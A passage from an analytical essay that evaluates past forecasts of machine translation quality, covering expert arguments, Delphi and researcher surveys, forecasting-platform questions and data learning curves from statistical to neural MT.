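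These sentences require a memory for grammatical gender more than knowledge of the world. Davis (2016), in *Winograd Schemas and Machine Translation*, proposed a test much closer to Bar-Hillel's example. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", "it" is the trophy. Changing "big" to "small" makes "it" the suitcase, and French then needs a different pronoun. In the English–Russian test, all ten systems passed all four items on personal pronouns, and their pass rate was 90.7% on 14 other items that required recognising that two expressions refer to the same thing.

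*English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent large test, in which 57 models chose the meaning of English words in context from a list of dictionary senses. The test did not involve translation. For years the best specialised systems had scored between 79% and 83% on the standard version of this task. The leading language models now score about 95% on a corrected version. Some of the answers still marked wrong involve distinctions so fine that three professional lexicographers often disagreed about them. Choosing from a list is easier than translating freely, so without a list the same models would probably get the sense right at most about 95% of the time.

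According to *Evaluating o1-Like LLMs* (2025), OpenAI's reasoning model o1 translated the ambiguous words in He and colleagues' test better than GPT-4o did. But reasoning models did worse than ordinary ones on sentences with ambiguous structure, because they made up missing context when reasoning.

### Levy and Murnane, Frey and Osborne

Economists later used the same form of argument to predict which jobs computers would take over. In *The New Division of Labor* (2004), Frank Levy and Richard Murnane argued that computers do well at tasks whose rules people can state, and that people would keep an advantage in "expert thinking" and "complex communication". They thought it hard to imagine anyone discovering the rules for a left turn across oncoming traffic. They also wrote that teaching, managing and selling require conversations involving such a broad range of information that exchanging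 it with a computer was "a long way off".

That claim is about conversation, so it applies to translation only indirectly, and it has no date. It also fails for the same reason as Bar-Hillel's. Levy and Murnane were right that nobody could write down the rules, but machines learned the tasks from examples instead. Google announced its self-driving cars in 2010. A year later, in *Race Against the Machine*, Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee cited those cars and a service that translated customers' chat messages as signs that the boundary between human and computer tasks had already moved.

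Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne's *The Future of Employment* (2013) replaced the verbal argument with a calculation. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they labelled 70 occupations as fully automatable or not. They then fitted a statistical model to nine characteristics of those jobs and used it to estimate a probability for each of 702 occupations. The nine characteristics stood for what they considered the remaining obstacles to automation:

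- perception and manipulation: finger dexterity, manual dexterity and work in cramped spaces
- creativity: originality and fine arts
- social intelligence: social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, and caring for others

Frey and Osborne estimated a 38% probability that computers could potentially do the work of interpreters and translators, counted as one occupation, within some unspecified number of years, "perhaps a decade or two". This put the occupation in the middle band, between 30% and 70%. They did not try to predict how many jobs would disappear, so translators' employment since then does not test the 38% estimate.

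None of the nine characteristics measures how much a job depends on understanding text, or on the knowledge that Bar-Hillel thought decisive. The model's data showed only that translators negotiate less than lawyers and use their hands less than surgeons. The omission is odd because Frey and Osborne explain elsewhere in the paper why translation was becoming easier to automate. Google could improve its system by checking it against United Nations documents that human experts had translated into six languages. This large stock of worked examples was probably the most important fact about the occupation for predicting its automation, but none of the characteristics measured it.

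### Hofstadter's change of mind

In January 2018 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who had translated poetry and written a long book about it, published "The Shallowness of Google Translate" in *The Atlantic*. He tested the program on, among other things, a short English passage about a couple who own two of everything, including "his car and her car" and "his towels and her towels". French possessives agree with the thing owned, not the owner, so Google Translate produced *sa voiture et sa voiture*, which a French reader could take as "his car and his car". Hofstadter's own version added *à elle* and *à lui* to show whose was whose. He argued that a translator has to picture the household to know that the addition is necessary, and that the program was only processing strings of words.

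He was more careful than Bar-Hillel about the future. He saw no reason in principle why machines could not one day understand language and translate it well, but he believed that day was extremely far off and admitted that he hoped it was.

Hofstadter's criticism described the output fairly, but it was weak evidence about overall quality because he had picked passages to expose a particular fault. Two months later Microsoft claimed human parity, which held up for the meaning of single news sentences but not for whole documents.

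By 2023 he had changed his mind about the pace of progress. The blog Planned Obsolescence quotes an interview in which he recalled expecting it to take "hundreds of years" before anything even remotely like a human mind appeared. He then described "unreachable goals" being reached one after another, starting with systems that "got better and better at translation between languages", and said the speed had caught him "completely" off guard. He did not withdraw his analysis of the sentences about cars and towels. He had been right about what the 2018 system lacked, but had assumed that adding it would take far longer than it did.

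### Three uses of decomposition

These forecasters used lists of abilities to name a difficulty, predict the order in which abilities would arrive, and predict a date. They did much better at some of these than at others.

These predictions were best at naming difficulties. In 1960 Bar-Hillel identified a fault that neural systems still had in 2020, which was that they made errors of common sense. That year, He and colleagues tested one system on sentences written to provoke such errors, and 71.6% of the errors they found were of this kind. The share would be lower in ordinary text. Hofstadter's diagnosis was also accurate for its time. Frey and Osborne did worst at this because their list left out the main difficulty of the job.

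Bar-Hillel was partly right about the order in which different kinds of machine translation would arrive. He expected rough translation for experts and post-edited translation to come well before fully automatic, high-quality translation, and they did. But he also thought that translation could not be both fully automatic and high quality, and METEO's translations of weather bulletins were a counterexample by 1977. His own reasoning could have allowed for this, because few words in a weather bulletin are ambiguous.

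A less obvious mistake was to expect that machines would need knowledge of the world before they could translate well. Systems came close to human translators on single sentences of news around 2016 to 2018, but in 2020 a neural system still did little better than guessing on He and colleagues' test of sentences that required common sense. These were different systems, and Microsoft's might have done better on the test than the one He and colleagues trained. Still, it seems that machines could translate most sentences well while they lacked common sense, because most sentences do not require it.

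Frey and Osborne's probabilities also imply a rough order in which jobs would be automated. They gave drivers of heavy trucks a 79% chance of automation, about twice the figure for translators. Machines have instead come much closer to doing translators' work than truck drivers'. More than a billion people use Google Translate alone, while people still drive nearly all heavy trucks, although driverless vehicles now operate in some places.

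Dates were the weakest use, and mostly the forecasters avoided giving any.

| Forecast | Standard | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bar-Hillel, 1960: never | Average qualified translator (milestone 4) | Wrong since 2025 on the early date for the milestone, not yet wrong on the late one |
| Levy and Murnane, 2004: "a long way off" | Rich conversation with a computer | No date to score; ChatGPT came 18 years later |
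| Frey and Osborne, 2013: 38%, perhaps within two decades | Whole job, including interpreting | Open until 2033; squared error 0.38 if it happens, 0.14 if not |
| Hofstadter, 2018: extremely far off | Translation with understanding | No date to score; the early date for milestone 4 came seven years later |

The early date for milestone 4 is the fairer one to judge Bar-Hillel by, because his standard was only the average translator. His weaker claim, that success was out of the question for the foreseeable future, was right by any reading. He also made a seldom-mentioned hopeful forecast that a partnership of machine and post-editor could compete commercially "in the near future". The US Air Force's post-edited translations were much more expensive than human ones in 1964, but by 1976 even the fully edited ones were slightly cheaper than finished human translations. His forecast for the one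 approach he recommended was therefore too optimistic by about a decade.

A list of the abilities machines lack is a poor basis for predicting dates because it does not show how quickly machines are gaining them. To get from "machines lack knowledge of sizes" to "never", Bar-Hillel had to assume something about how machines would get that knowledge, and his only evidence for that assumption was the methods he had seen.

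### In Bar-Hillel's defence

Bar-Hillel was right about those methods, and no system of hand-written rules ever reached the level of a professional translator on general text. Well-informed colleagues agreed with him at the time. Oettinger (1963), who led MT research at Harvard and later sat on ALPAC, accepted the main outlines of the critique. In 1962 Bar-Hillel described a growing minority who thought that MT would probably not escape its impasse "without a radical change in the whole approach", and the field has since made two such changes.

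One can also argue that the remaining errors are the kind Bar-Hillel predicted. *Plausibility as Commonsense Reasoning* (2026) tested people and language models on Turkish sentences in which a clause could describe either of two nouns. People used their knowledge of what usually happens to choose between the nouns, while the models did so unreliably. According to the study, the models may well have this knowledge but do not consistently apply it when the grammar allows both readings. Bar-Hillel raised almost exactly this problem when he asked McCarthy about picking the relevant facts out of millions.

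The English–Russian test supports him only in part. Its hardest category was fixed expressions, with 80.4%, and many other failures were matters of style, such as Russian word order or pronouns that a Russian writer would leave out. A few failures do fit his analysis. For senators who "sponsor" a law, many systems used a Russian word that suggests they are paying for it. The worst result was 50.0%, on 11 items about semantic roles, the parts that people or things play in the action a verb describes. But the category that matches his example, words with several meanings, was the easiest.

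Current systems can also make the opposite mistake of relying too much on plausibility. Wu, Court and Elsner (2026), in *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?*, had nine models translate Mandarin nouns in sentences where the noun fit the context and in sentences where it did not, such as one about whether programmers are ripe. The models gave the noun its usual meaning in 86% of the sentences where it fit, but in only 71% of those where it did not. Most of the nine were fairly small, older models, so the best systems may do better. Bar-Hillel had noticed the same difficulty for readers. He wrote that his paragraph about Little John might be part of a fairy tale, in which case the box could be inside a fountain pen.

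Bar-Hillel's most useful warning today may be about fluent output. Some groups in the 1950s would accept fluent translations that were about 95% correct. He thought such translations were worse than clumsy ones that showed where the translation was doubtful, because a reader would have few clues to which sentences were wrong and might act on one of them.

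## Predictions by surveys, panels and forecasting platforms

In 1963, three years after Bar-Hillel called good machine translation unattainable, researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, began asking experts when various inventions, including automatic translators, would arrive. They used a Delphi survey, in which experts answer in several rounds and see the group's earlier answers. In *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, Gordon and Helmer (1964) preferred this to a committee meeting, where people may follow a persuasive speaker or refuse to abandon an opinion they have stated in public.

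RAND approached about 150 people, and 82 of them answered at least one questionnaire. Just over half were RAND's own staff or consultants. They sat on six panels, including one on scientific breakthroughs and one on automation, and each panel received four questionnaires about two months apart. Panels averaged 14 or 15 replies per round.

The science panel shows how the rounds worked:

1. The panellists named inventions that they thought both urgently needed and feasible within 50 years. This produced a list of 49.
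2. For each invention, they divided their probability among several periods. The organisers worked out the year by which each person's probability reached 50%, and took the median.
3. The organisers reported where the panel roughly agreed. On some of the other inventions, they asked people with unusual dates for their reasons.
4. The panellists saw the majority's date and the minority's reasons, and gave their dates again.

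Answers could change by decades when a question was repeated. The median date for the widespread use of drugs that change personality went from 2050 to 2000 and then to 1983. The organisers had reworded the question and some panellists had dropped out, so the discussion of reasons may not explain the whole change. Across all the repeated questions, the range containing the middle half of the answers typically shrank to five-eighths of its original width. This shows growing agreement, which is useful only if the group is moving towards the right date.

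### RAND's two translators

The science panel expected "automated language translators" in about 1972. The automation panel expected a stricter item, an automatic translator with "correct grammar", in about 1978. In Gordon and Helmer's charts, which list the inventions in order of median date, the science panel's translator comes between new ultra-light materials (1971) and reliable weather forecasts (1975). The automation panel's comes between the tracking of all aircraft (1974) and the widespread use of automatic decisions in management (1979).

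The panels were not very sure of such dates. When the median answer put an invention *x* years away, the middle half of the answers typically ran from two-thirds of *x* to five-thirds of *x*. If the translators were typical, that range was roughly 1969 to 1977 for the plain one and 1973 to 1987 for the grammatical one. The science, automation and space panels also gave the year by which they were 90% confident an invention would exist, which was usually 1.8 times as far away as the 50% year. At that ratio, they would have been 90% confident of a plain translator by 1978 and a grammatical one by 1989.

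Gordon and Helmer combined the panels' answers into a picture of the world in 1984, in which satellites and "automatic translating machines" improve communication between countries. They expected automated communication to have produced a universal language by 2000, which would have reduced the need for translation.

*How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (Bauman 2020), a short look back published by RAND, counts automated translators among the predictions that came true. That prediction did come true, but whether it did so on time depends on what the panellists meant.

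| Forecast | Possible meaning | Reached | Error in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translators, about 1972 | Usable gist for expert readers | 1964–1976 | −8 to +4 |
| Translators, about 1972 | Usable gist for the general public | 1997 | +25 |
| Correct grammar, about 1978 | Publishable weather reports | 1977 | −1 |
| Correct grammar, about 1978 | Level of an untrained bilingual on most text | 2016–2024 | +38 to +46 |
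| Better world communication by 1984 | Usable gist for the general public | 1997 | +13 |

The forecast for 1972 looks good if a crude translator for specialists was enough, but the panellists probably had something better in mind, because the US Air Force put such a system into full operation in 1964, the year of the report. Judging the forecast of a grammatical translator by the weather reports is generous, because the item does not mention a restricted subject. On general text the panel was about four decades too optimistic. The true error may be nearer the low end of the range, since a system can write correct grammar before it gets the meaning right.

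Gordon and Helmer thought that perhaps most of their questions were ambiguous, and regretted asking for a single date for developments that were bound to be gradual. They also admitted that nobody could be an expert on everything a panel covered. A panel on "automation" had to judge translation along with robot servants, automated highways and medical diagnosis, so its median forecast may reflect very little knowledge of translation.

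### Later Delphi surveys

Asking for more than one date can make such questions clearer. In *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society*, Firschein, Fischler and colleagues (1973) used a Delphi survey to ask AI experts when each of a set of hypothetical products would exist as a prototype and when it would be on sale. In machine translation the two dates could be far apart. The Georgetown-IBM program of 1954 was a working prototype in a narrow sense, but ten years passed before the Air Force had a system in full operation, and over forty before the public had a free one.

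Japan has run national Delphi surveys about every five years since 1971, each looking some 30 years ahead. The first had 644 topics and 2,482 responses, and by 1992 the number of topics had grown to 1,149. *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* (Yokoo, 2011) reports that expert panels judged about 70% of the topics in the first five surveys to have come true at least in part.

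That figure can't be compared with an error in years. The panels did not compare the predicted dates with the actual ones, because it was often hard to say exactly when something had happened. They also counted a topic as partly realised if it had come true from some points of view but not others. By that standard, RAND's forecast of machine translators would have counted as partly realised in the 1970s and would still count as a success today, however late the full version came.

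Repeating a survey, however, shows whether a predicted date keeps receding. In Japan, the expected date for preventing the spread of cancer within the body moved later in every survey, and by the ninth the experts expected general use in 2032. The experts also erred in the other direction, predicting in the 1997 survey that scientists would clone livestock from body cells by 2015. Just after they answered, the announcement of Dolly the sheep showed that this had already happened. Yokoo sees this as a weakness of the method, since a median can hide the opinion of a minority who know about a coming breakthrough.

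### Three questions in 2016

The best-known survey forecast of translation comes from machine-learning researchers. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey of people who had published at two leading conferences in 2015. Of the 1,634 people contacted, 352 replied in May and June 2016, and random subsets of them estimated when each of 32 tasks would be feasible. A task was feasible if one of the best-funded laboratories could choose to do it and succeed within a year.

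Three of the tasks concerned translation:

- Untrained bilingual: translate about as well as someone "fluent in both languages but unskilled at translation", for most types of text and most popular languages, including difficult ones such as Czech, Chinese and Arabic. This is milestone 3.
- Subtitles: translate speech in a new language, having learned that language only from an unlimited supply of subtitled films. The system may also use ordinary training data for other languages.
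- Rosetta stone: translate a text from a newly discovered and difficult language into English as well as a team of experts, using a single other document that exists in both languages and contains all the words in the text.

| Task | People asked | Years to a 10%, 50% and 90% chance | Published median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained bilingual | 42 | 3, 7, 15 | 8 |
| Subtitles | 38 | 5, 10, 15 | 10 |
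| Rosetta stone | 35 | 10, 20, 50 | 16.6 |

The two sets of figures differ because the survey asked the question in two ways. Some people gave the number of years until the chance that the task would be feasible reached 10%, 50% and 90%. The middle column shows the medians of their answers, taken from a later scoring of the survey. Others gave the chance that the task would be feasible within a certain number of years. Grace and colleagues published only a combined figure. To get it, they fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves and found the year in which the average reached 50%.

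The two ways of asking are logically equivalent, but they produced different answers. On the survey's main question, about machines that outperform people at every task, respondents who named years gave forecasts about 29% shorter than those who named probabilities, after adjusting for region, seniority and other differences. On the question about translating as well as an untrained bilingual, the difference between 7 and 8 years hardly affects the score.

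The paper's summary gives the forecast as AI outperforming humans at "translating languages (by 2024)", and the caption to the main chart describes the standard for every task as expert or professional performance. The question had set a much lower standard for translation. Someone who knew only the summary could easily conclude that the researchers had predicted milestone 4, the level of a professional, and score their forecast against the wrong standard.

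The subtitle and Rosetta stone forecasts are harder to score. The 50% date for subtitles is 2026, but a fair test needs a language that the system has been exposed to only through films, and developers normally train on whatever text they can find. For the Rosetta stone, even the 10% date is 2026, and the Kalamang test is not similar enough to this task to be used to score the forecast.

### A dispute about whether the milestone had come

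In February 2023 a forecasting researcher scored the survey's forecasts for all 32 tasks. The survey allowed a laboratory a year to build each system, so the researcher compared the probabilities respondents gave for 5.5 years after the survey with what laboratories had publicly achieved after 6.5 years. By this count, laboratories had achieved 10 of the tasks, and the respondents' answers implied about nine. The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.21, a little better than the 0.25 they would have had if every answer were 50%.

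The researcher also tested how the score would change if the forecast dates were different. It would have been 0.26 if every date had been 1.5 times as far away, and 0.29 if every date had been closer by the same factor. This suggests that the respondents had the overall pace about right. They did worse on particular fields, expecting too little progress in text and code and too much in games and robotics.

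The scoring counted the untrained-bilingual task as not yet achieved, and not everyone agreed. Another forecaster had meant to count it as achieved after a few quick tests of ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI had released three months earlier. The researcher answered with several pieces of evidence:

- Two friends who were fluent in two languages, and another who had taken a university course in translation, all thought they could translate web pages better than AI.
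- The English edition of *Le Monde* had journalists edit translations that agencies made with the help of AI.
- One organisation still paid bilingual students without training to translate between English and Chinese.

The other forecaster conceded, though with more doubt about translation than about any other task. A third person reported that AI usually translated between English and Italian better than they did, but did poorly with idioms.

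None of this is strong evidence. The newspaper was aiming at publishable journalism, which is closer to milestone 4. Employers can keep paying people for years after a machine could do the work, as the history of translators' jobs shows. The friends addressed the right question, but there were only three of them and they were judging their own work. The WMT competitions of 2022 and 2023 are also inconclusive. Human references still mostly came first, but professionals had written them, so a machine could have lost to them and still beaten an untrained bilingual.

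Counting the task as not achieved affected the overall result more than one task in 32 should. The scoring rounded each forecast down to the last probability that the respondents had given. They had given the task a 10% chance of being achieved within 3 years and a 50% chance within 7, so after 5.5 years their forecast counted as only 10%. Because the task was counted as not achieved, the squared error was 0.01. If the researcher had counted it as achieved, the error would have been 0.81 and the Brier score for the whole survey would have risen from 0.21 to 0.24. Readers also disputed whether AI could yet write a good high-school history essay. Changing both decisions would have raised the survey's score to 0.26, which is worse than forecasting 50% every time.

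Most of this sensitivity comes from the rounding. A straight line between 10% at 3 years and 50% at 7 gives 35% at 5.5 years. The squared error would then be 0.12 if the task had not been achieved and 0.42 if it had, a much smaller difference. The survey's score is therefore weak evidence either way about whether the experts were skilled.

### The 2016 forecast under both readings

Nearly four years later, more evidence is available. The quality tests date milestone 3 to 2016 on the loosest reading of "most text" and to 2024 on the strictest.

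With the early date, the forecast of 7 years was 7 years too pessimistic and the published figure of 8 years was 8 years too pessimistic. With the late date, the first was one year too optimistic and the second was exactly right. The probabilities can be scored too:

| Forecast | Outcome if reached in 2016 | Squared error | Outcome if reached in 2024 | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% by 2019 | Yes | 0.81 | No | 0.01 |
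| 50% by 2023 | Yes | 0.25 | No | 0.25 |
| 90% by 2031 | Yes | 0.01 | Yes | 0.01 |
| Brier score | | 0.36 | | 0.09 |

The survey's definition of "feasible" could move the late date to 2023, since a laboratory that achieved something in 2024 might already have been able, in 2023, to do it within a year. This does not change the Brier score, because a 50% forecast scores 0.25 whether or not the event happens.

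The late reading is fairer to the survey's wording, which covered most types of text and named Czech, Chinese and Arabic. Google's 2016 tests used only simple, isolated sentences and included neither Czech nor Arabic. One could even argue for 2025, when WMT tested translation from English into all three languages. The best machine beat the professional reference translation in Chinese and Czech and came close to it in Egyptian Arabic. Machines had very probably met the survey's standard by then, since it was only the level of an untrained bilingual. With a date of 2025, the published forecast would be one year too early, and its Brier score would still be 0.09.

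The survey by Grace and colleagues produced the most accurate dated forecast of general translation in the record so far. The forecast was difficult to make at the time. Christopher Manning had warned only months earlier that neural networks might bring only modest gains in language, and Google had not yet switched to neural translation. Most respondents were probably not translation specialists, since the survey invited researchers from all areas of machine learning.

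This is still only one forecast, and its score would have been 0.09 for any arrival after 2019 and up to 2031. The score therefore can't distinguish a precise prediction from a vague one that happened to cover the right decade.

### Whether the date kept receding

In 1964 the science panel expected automatic translators in about eight years. In 2016 machine-learning researchers also estimated about eight years, but for a higher standard, translation at the level of an untrained bilingual. By then hundreds of millions of people were using automatic translators that would have met the wording of the 1964 forecast.

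A better comparison is a 2019 survey, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress*, that asked nine researchers about "human-level translation". Their median answers were 5 years for a 10% chance, 10 years for 50% and 20 years for 90%. If they had the same standard in mind as the 2016 respondents, the expected date moved from 2023 or 2024 to 2029 in three years, even though neural translation had succeeded in the meantime. Measured against the late date for milestone 3, the 2019 median was five years too pessimistic, so the 2019 survey was less accurate than the 2016 one.

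Nine people are too few to show a trend. Their answers for a 50% chance ranged from 1 to 200 years and averaged 30.6 years, three times the median. Without the answer of 200, the average would have been about 9. In a small survey, one extreme answer can change the average a lot while barely changing the median.

When researchers answered a similar list of tasks in 2022, some predicted dates moved closer. The median forecast for an AI song good enough for the American top 40 fell from 10 years to about 5. But several answers showed poor knowledge of current systems. The forecaster who had disputed the translation score complained that respondents still put tasks about five years away that ChatGPT performed within months, and at least one that a system had already performed. The scorer agreed that many of the forecasts looked bad. If that is right, some of the 2016 survey's accuracy may have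 been luck, and a survey's "years from now" partly measures how closely respondents follow the news.

### A question that anyone could check

Forecasting platforms avoid many of these disputes by defining success in advance. In 2017 Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter and revise predictions, opened the question *When will machine translation achieve a "word accuracy score"*. It asked for the year in which a system would score 45 on BLEU when translating from English to French. The best score at the time was 40.56, from a team led by Google researchers. A credible published paper reporting a score of 45 would settle the question if its test was comparable to earlier ones.

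The target of 45 BLEU was chosen as roughly halfway between 40.56 and 50, a score assumed to be comparable to professional human translation. That assumption is weak because BLEU depends on the test set and the reference's wording, so no fixed score marks the level of a professional. For this language pair, Google had already seen BLEU rise while human ratings fell. A gain of 4.44 points would probably reflect some real improvement, but it would not show that machines were halfway to the level of a professional.

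The 2016 survey by Grace and colleagues asked about something that matters to readers, but people were still arguing about the answer almost seven years later. Metaculus users could settle their question by looking up a number, but a perfect forecast of that number would reveal little about when machines would match human translators. A question could have been both important and possible to settle if it had specified the languages and kinds of text, and had professional judges compare machine translations with those of untrained bilinguals without knowing which was which. Someone would have had to pay for that test, which is probably why forecasters so often make do with a score that researchers already publish.

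## Predictions from curves of data and translation quality

Automatic scores also let researchers forecast translation quality from measurements. This was hardly feasible with rule-based MT, because the main input was the work of writing rules, and a hundred new rules could improve a system, change nothing or interfere with older rules. Statistical MT learns from text, which is easy to count. Researchers can train the same program on a small part of their text, then repeatedly double the amount, and score each version on the same test sentences. Plotting the scores against the amount of text gives a learning curve.

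In statistical MT these curves had a convenient shape. Every doubling of the training text added roughly the same number of points, which means that

score = *a* + *b* × log₂(amount of text)

where *b* is the gain per doubling. Gaining *G* more points then takes *G*/*b* doublings, or 2^(*G*/*b*) times as much text. If the supply of text doubles every *T* years, it takes *T* × *G*/*b* years. A forecaster can get a date this way without judging which abilities machines lack.

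### Google's gains per doubling

Franz Och, who had joined Google in 2004, measured *b* for translation from Arabic into English. His tutorial for other researchers, *Statistical Machine Translation* (Och 2005), gave two values. Each doubling of the news text for the language model, the part of the system that scores how plausible the output is as English, added about 0.5 BLEU points between 75 million and 18 billion words. Doubling the parallel text added about 2.5 points, but parallel text was much scarcer. Google had about 150 million words of it, while its largest language model used 219 billion words from the web.

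Och used these gains to forecast that quadrupling both kinds of text would raise the score from 53 to 59. He credited each kind with three points, although by his own rates the parallel text should add five and the news text one, for the same total.

He also estimated that a human translator would score 63. The test came with four human translations of every sentence, so he could score each one against the other three and adjust for the smaller number of references. If the two figures are comparable, Och's rates show how much more text the system needed to match the human score:

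| Text that grows | Gain per doubling | Doublings needed | Increase in text |
|---|---|---|---|
| News text only | 0.5 | 20 | about 1,000,000 times |
| Parallel text only | 2.5 | 4 | 16 times |
| Both | 3.0 | 3.3 | 10 times |

Collecting sixteen times as much parallel text, or 2.4 billion words, would have been ambitious but conceivable, while nobody could have collected a million times as much news.

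Och did not make this calculation, and he gave a good reason to distrust it. On some tests, machine translations had already scored above the human estimate even though people still judged them worse. He concluded that BLEU could not rank translations of human quality and that the field might need a new measure as MT improved. Even an accurate extrapolation of the score could therefore be a poor guide to milestone 3 (the level of an untrained bilingual). His forecast also had no date, because it depended on how soon Google could find the text.

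Google found the English text quickly. *Large Language Models in Machine Translation* (Brants, Popat and colleagues, 2007) described language models that, according to Saphra and colleagues, used up to 2 trillion tokens (words and punctuation marks). That is about nine times the web text of 2005, or slightly more than three doublings. At 0.5 points per doubling, the extra text would add about 1.6 points, and probably less, because general web text is less useful than news text for a test on news. Saphra and colleagues also write that once Google had caught up with the available computers, every further step meant doubling the text, and therefore either doubling the spending on hardware or waiting for it to get cheaper. Well-funded groups looked for quicker gains elsewhere.

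### An experiment with 200 systems

Turchi, De Bie and Cristianini (2008), in *Learning Performance of a Machine Translation System*, investigated whether more training text would ever be enough. At the University of Bristol, they used Moses, a free statistical system, and 1,259,914 pairs of Spanish and English sentences from the European Parliament. They chose 20 training sizes, from 5% to 100% of this corpus, and drew ten random samples of each size. Training a separate system on each of the 200 samples took a computer cluster several weeks. Each system translated 2,000 sentences from outside its training text. With ten systems per size, the averages were precise enough to extrapolate.

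They scored the systems with NIST, a relative of BLEU that gives more weight to informative word sequences, so matching a rare phrase counts for more than matching *of the*. The scores, which are not on a scale of 0 to 100, rose quickly at first and then more slowly, reaching about 7.5 with the largest samples.

To find out whether the program had reached its limit, the researchers also tested the systems on sentences from their own training text, where they scored about 11. The systems had not memorised the answers, because they stored phrases of at most seven words and most of the test sentences had more than 20. The program could evidently produce much better translations when it had all the necessary phrases. A line at about 15 on the researchers' chart represents human translation.

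In another experiment, they added random noise to the probabilities in one system. Even when the noise could double a probability or reduce it to zero, the score fell only slightly. They put the loss at 10%, although the scale of their chart only has room for a loss of less than 4%. Either way, which phrases the system had stored mattered much more than their exact probabilities.

Turchi and colleagues blamed Zipf's law, which says that a few words are very common while most are rare. New text mostly repeats common phrases, but the next document will always contain some new ones, however much text a system has already processed. Och's figures show that two thirds of the distinct five-word sequences in Google's count of more than 200 billion words occurred only once.

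The researchers concluded that neither realistic amounts of extra text nor better statistics would close the gap. They recommended linguistic rules, which could, for example, generate artificial training sentences from existing ones. They also recommended active learning, in which a program selects the sentences that would improve it most and people translate them. But they acknowledged that "radically different representations of language" might change this.

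### How much text the gap implied

Turchi and colleagues did not calculate how much text it would take to get from 7.5 to 11. The slope of their curve allows a rough estimate:

1. The largest samples were 20 times the size of the smallest, which is 4.3 doublings.
2. Over that range the score rose by about 0.65 points. This is an approximate reading of the chart, whose scale runs only from 6.8 to 7.6.
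3. The gain was therefore about 0.15 points per doubling.
4. At that rate, the missing 3.5 points would take about 23 doublings, or eight million times as much text.

That comes to roughly ten trillion pairs of sentences. The estimate is sensitive to the slope, which is slightly too low because the researchers drew sentence pairs with replacement, leaving many duplicates in the largest samples. Counting only different pairs reduces the estimate to about 20 doublings, or a million times as much text, which was also unobtainable. Their pessimism about data was therefore reasonable given the curve.

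The line at 15 was a poorer guide. Turchi and colleagues obtained it by comparing the human reference translation with itself, so it marks the score for a perfect match. A second professional would choose different words and score lower, just as Och's human translators scored an estimated 63 out of 100. The distance to human quality was smaller than it looks on the chart, and a human translator might not have scored 11.

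If parallel text had doubled every two years, the estimated 23 doublings would have taken 46 years, until 2054. Machines reached milestone 3 between 2016 and 2024. A forecast based on the curve would therefore have been about three decades too pessimistic, though the comparison is loose because a NIST score of 11 does not correspond to any of the milestones.

*Learning to Translate* (Turchi, 2012) found the same constant gain per doubling of training data for other language pairs and other statistical systems. It said the curve's general shape was unlikely to change without major changes in how systems model language and learn. This was right, and Google made such a change four years later when it switched to neural MT. No one could have predicted from the curve that the change was so close.

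The recommendation to add linguistic rules was much less successful. Saphra and colleagues report that years of work on syntax and semantics produced no lasting inventions in statistical MT. Google tested promising methods of this kind, but its statistical system was still essentially a table of phrases when the company retired it.

### The neural curve

Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, measured learning curves for the old method and the new one on the same text. They had 385.7 million English words with their Spanish translations, and trained systems on all of it, half of it, a quarter and so on down to 1/1,024. One statistical system used only this parallel text. Another also had a language model trained on about 2 billion additional words of Spanish. The test consisted of news stories. Slides for Khayrallah and Koehn (2018), in *On the Impact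 of Various Types of Noise on Neural Machine Translation*, give the BLEU score at every size, and these are seven of the eleven:

| English words of parallel text | Statistical | Statistical with extra Spanish | Neural |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 million | 16.4 | 21.8 | 1.6 |
| 1.5 million | 19.6 | 24.9 | 11.9 |
| 6 million | 22.2 | 26.9 | 18.2 |
| 12 million | 23.5 | 27.9 | 22.4 |
| 24 million | 24.7 | 28.6 | 25.7 |
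| 96 million | 26.9 | 29.6 | 29.2 |
| 386 million | 28.6 | 30.4 | 31.1 |

The neural system was useless when trained on the least text. It turned "A Republican strategy to counter the re-election of Obama" into grammatical Spanish about a coordinating body for the announcement of self-determination. When trained on 12 million words, it translated the same phrase correctly.

Anyone who compared the methods on six million words or fewer would have rejected neural MT. The neural system overtook the plain statistical system at about 15 million words, and the statistical system with extra Spanish text somewhere between 96 and 193 million. With all the text, the neural system led the plain statistical one by 2.5 points. By then the plain system was gaining about 0.8 points with each doubling of the parallel text, so it would have needed three more doublings, or eight times as much text, to catch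 up.

The European Parliament corpus of 2008 may already have been large enough for neural MT to outperform statistical MT. If its sentences averaged 25 words, it had about 31 million words, twice the amount at which the two curves crossed. The comparison is tentative because the translation direction was reversed and the type of text was different, but it suggests that Turchi and colleagues needed a better method, and computers fast enough to run it, more than they needed more text.

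Extrapolating the early part of the neural curve would have produced the opposite error. The neural system gained an average of 4.4 points per doubling over the first three doublings. A straight line through those results gives a score of 45 for the full text, but the actual score was 31.1. By the last doubling, the gain had shrunk to 0.8 points, the same as for the statistical system. The constant gain per doubling that Saphra and colleagues report for every era therefore describes neural MT only roughly.

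A learning curve also applies only to the kind of text used to measure it. Koehn and Knowles trained separate German–English systems on law, medicine, software, the Koran and film subtitles. The neural system trained on medical text scored 39.4 on other medical text and 3.9 on law, while the statistical system trained on medical text scored 43.5 and 10.2. The neural system trained on software text translated the German for "Look around you" as "Switches to paused". Milestone 3 requires good translation of most kinds of text, so a curve for news or parliamentary debates is incomplete evidence about when machines will reach it.

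### Learning from text that nobody has translated

Large language models weakened the link between parallel text and translation quality, because they learn mostly from ordinary text. By 2024 they were coming close to a human learner on the Kalamang test when given only a few hundred sentence pairs and some reference material. Koehn and Knowles's neural system had produced nonsense even with far more parallel text. The scores are not directly comparable, but a forecaster who counted only parallel text would have expected large language models to fail.

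Two methods can get very different results from similar amounts of ordinary text, so the amount of text was not the whole explanation either. Saphra and colleagues point out that Google's 2007 language model was trained on 2 trillion tokens, which is comparable to the training text of modern large language models. Google's model counted short sequences of words and helped choose among phrases that another part of the system supplied, whereas a modern model can produce the whole translation itself. Extending the 2007 curve would not have revealed this difference in results.

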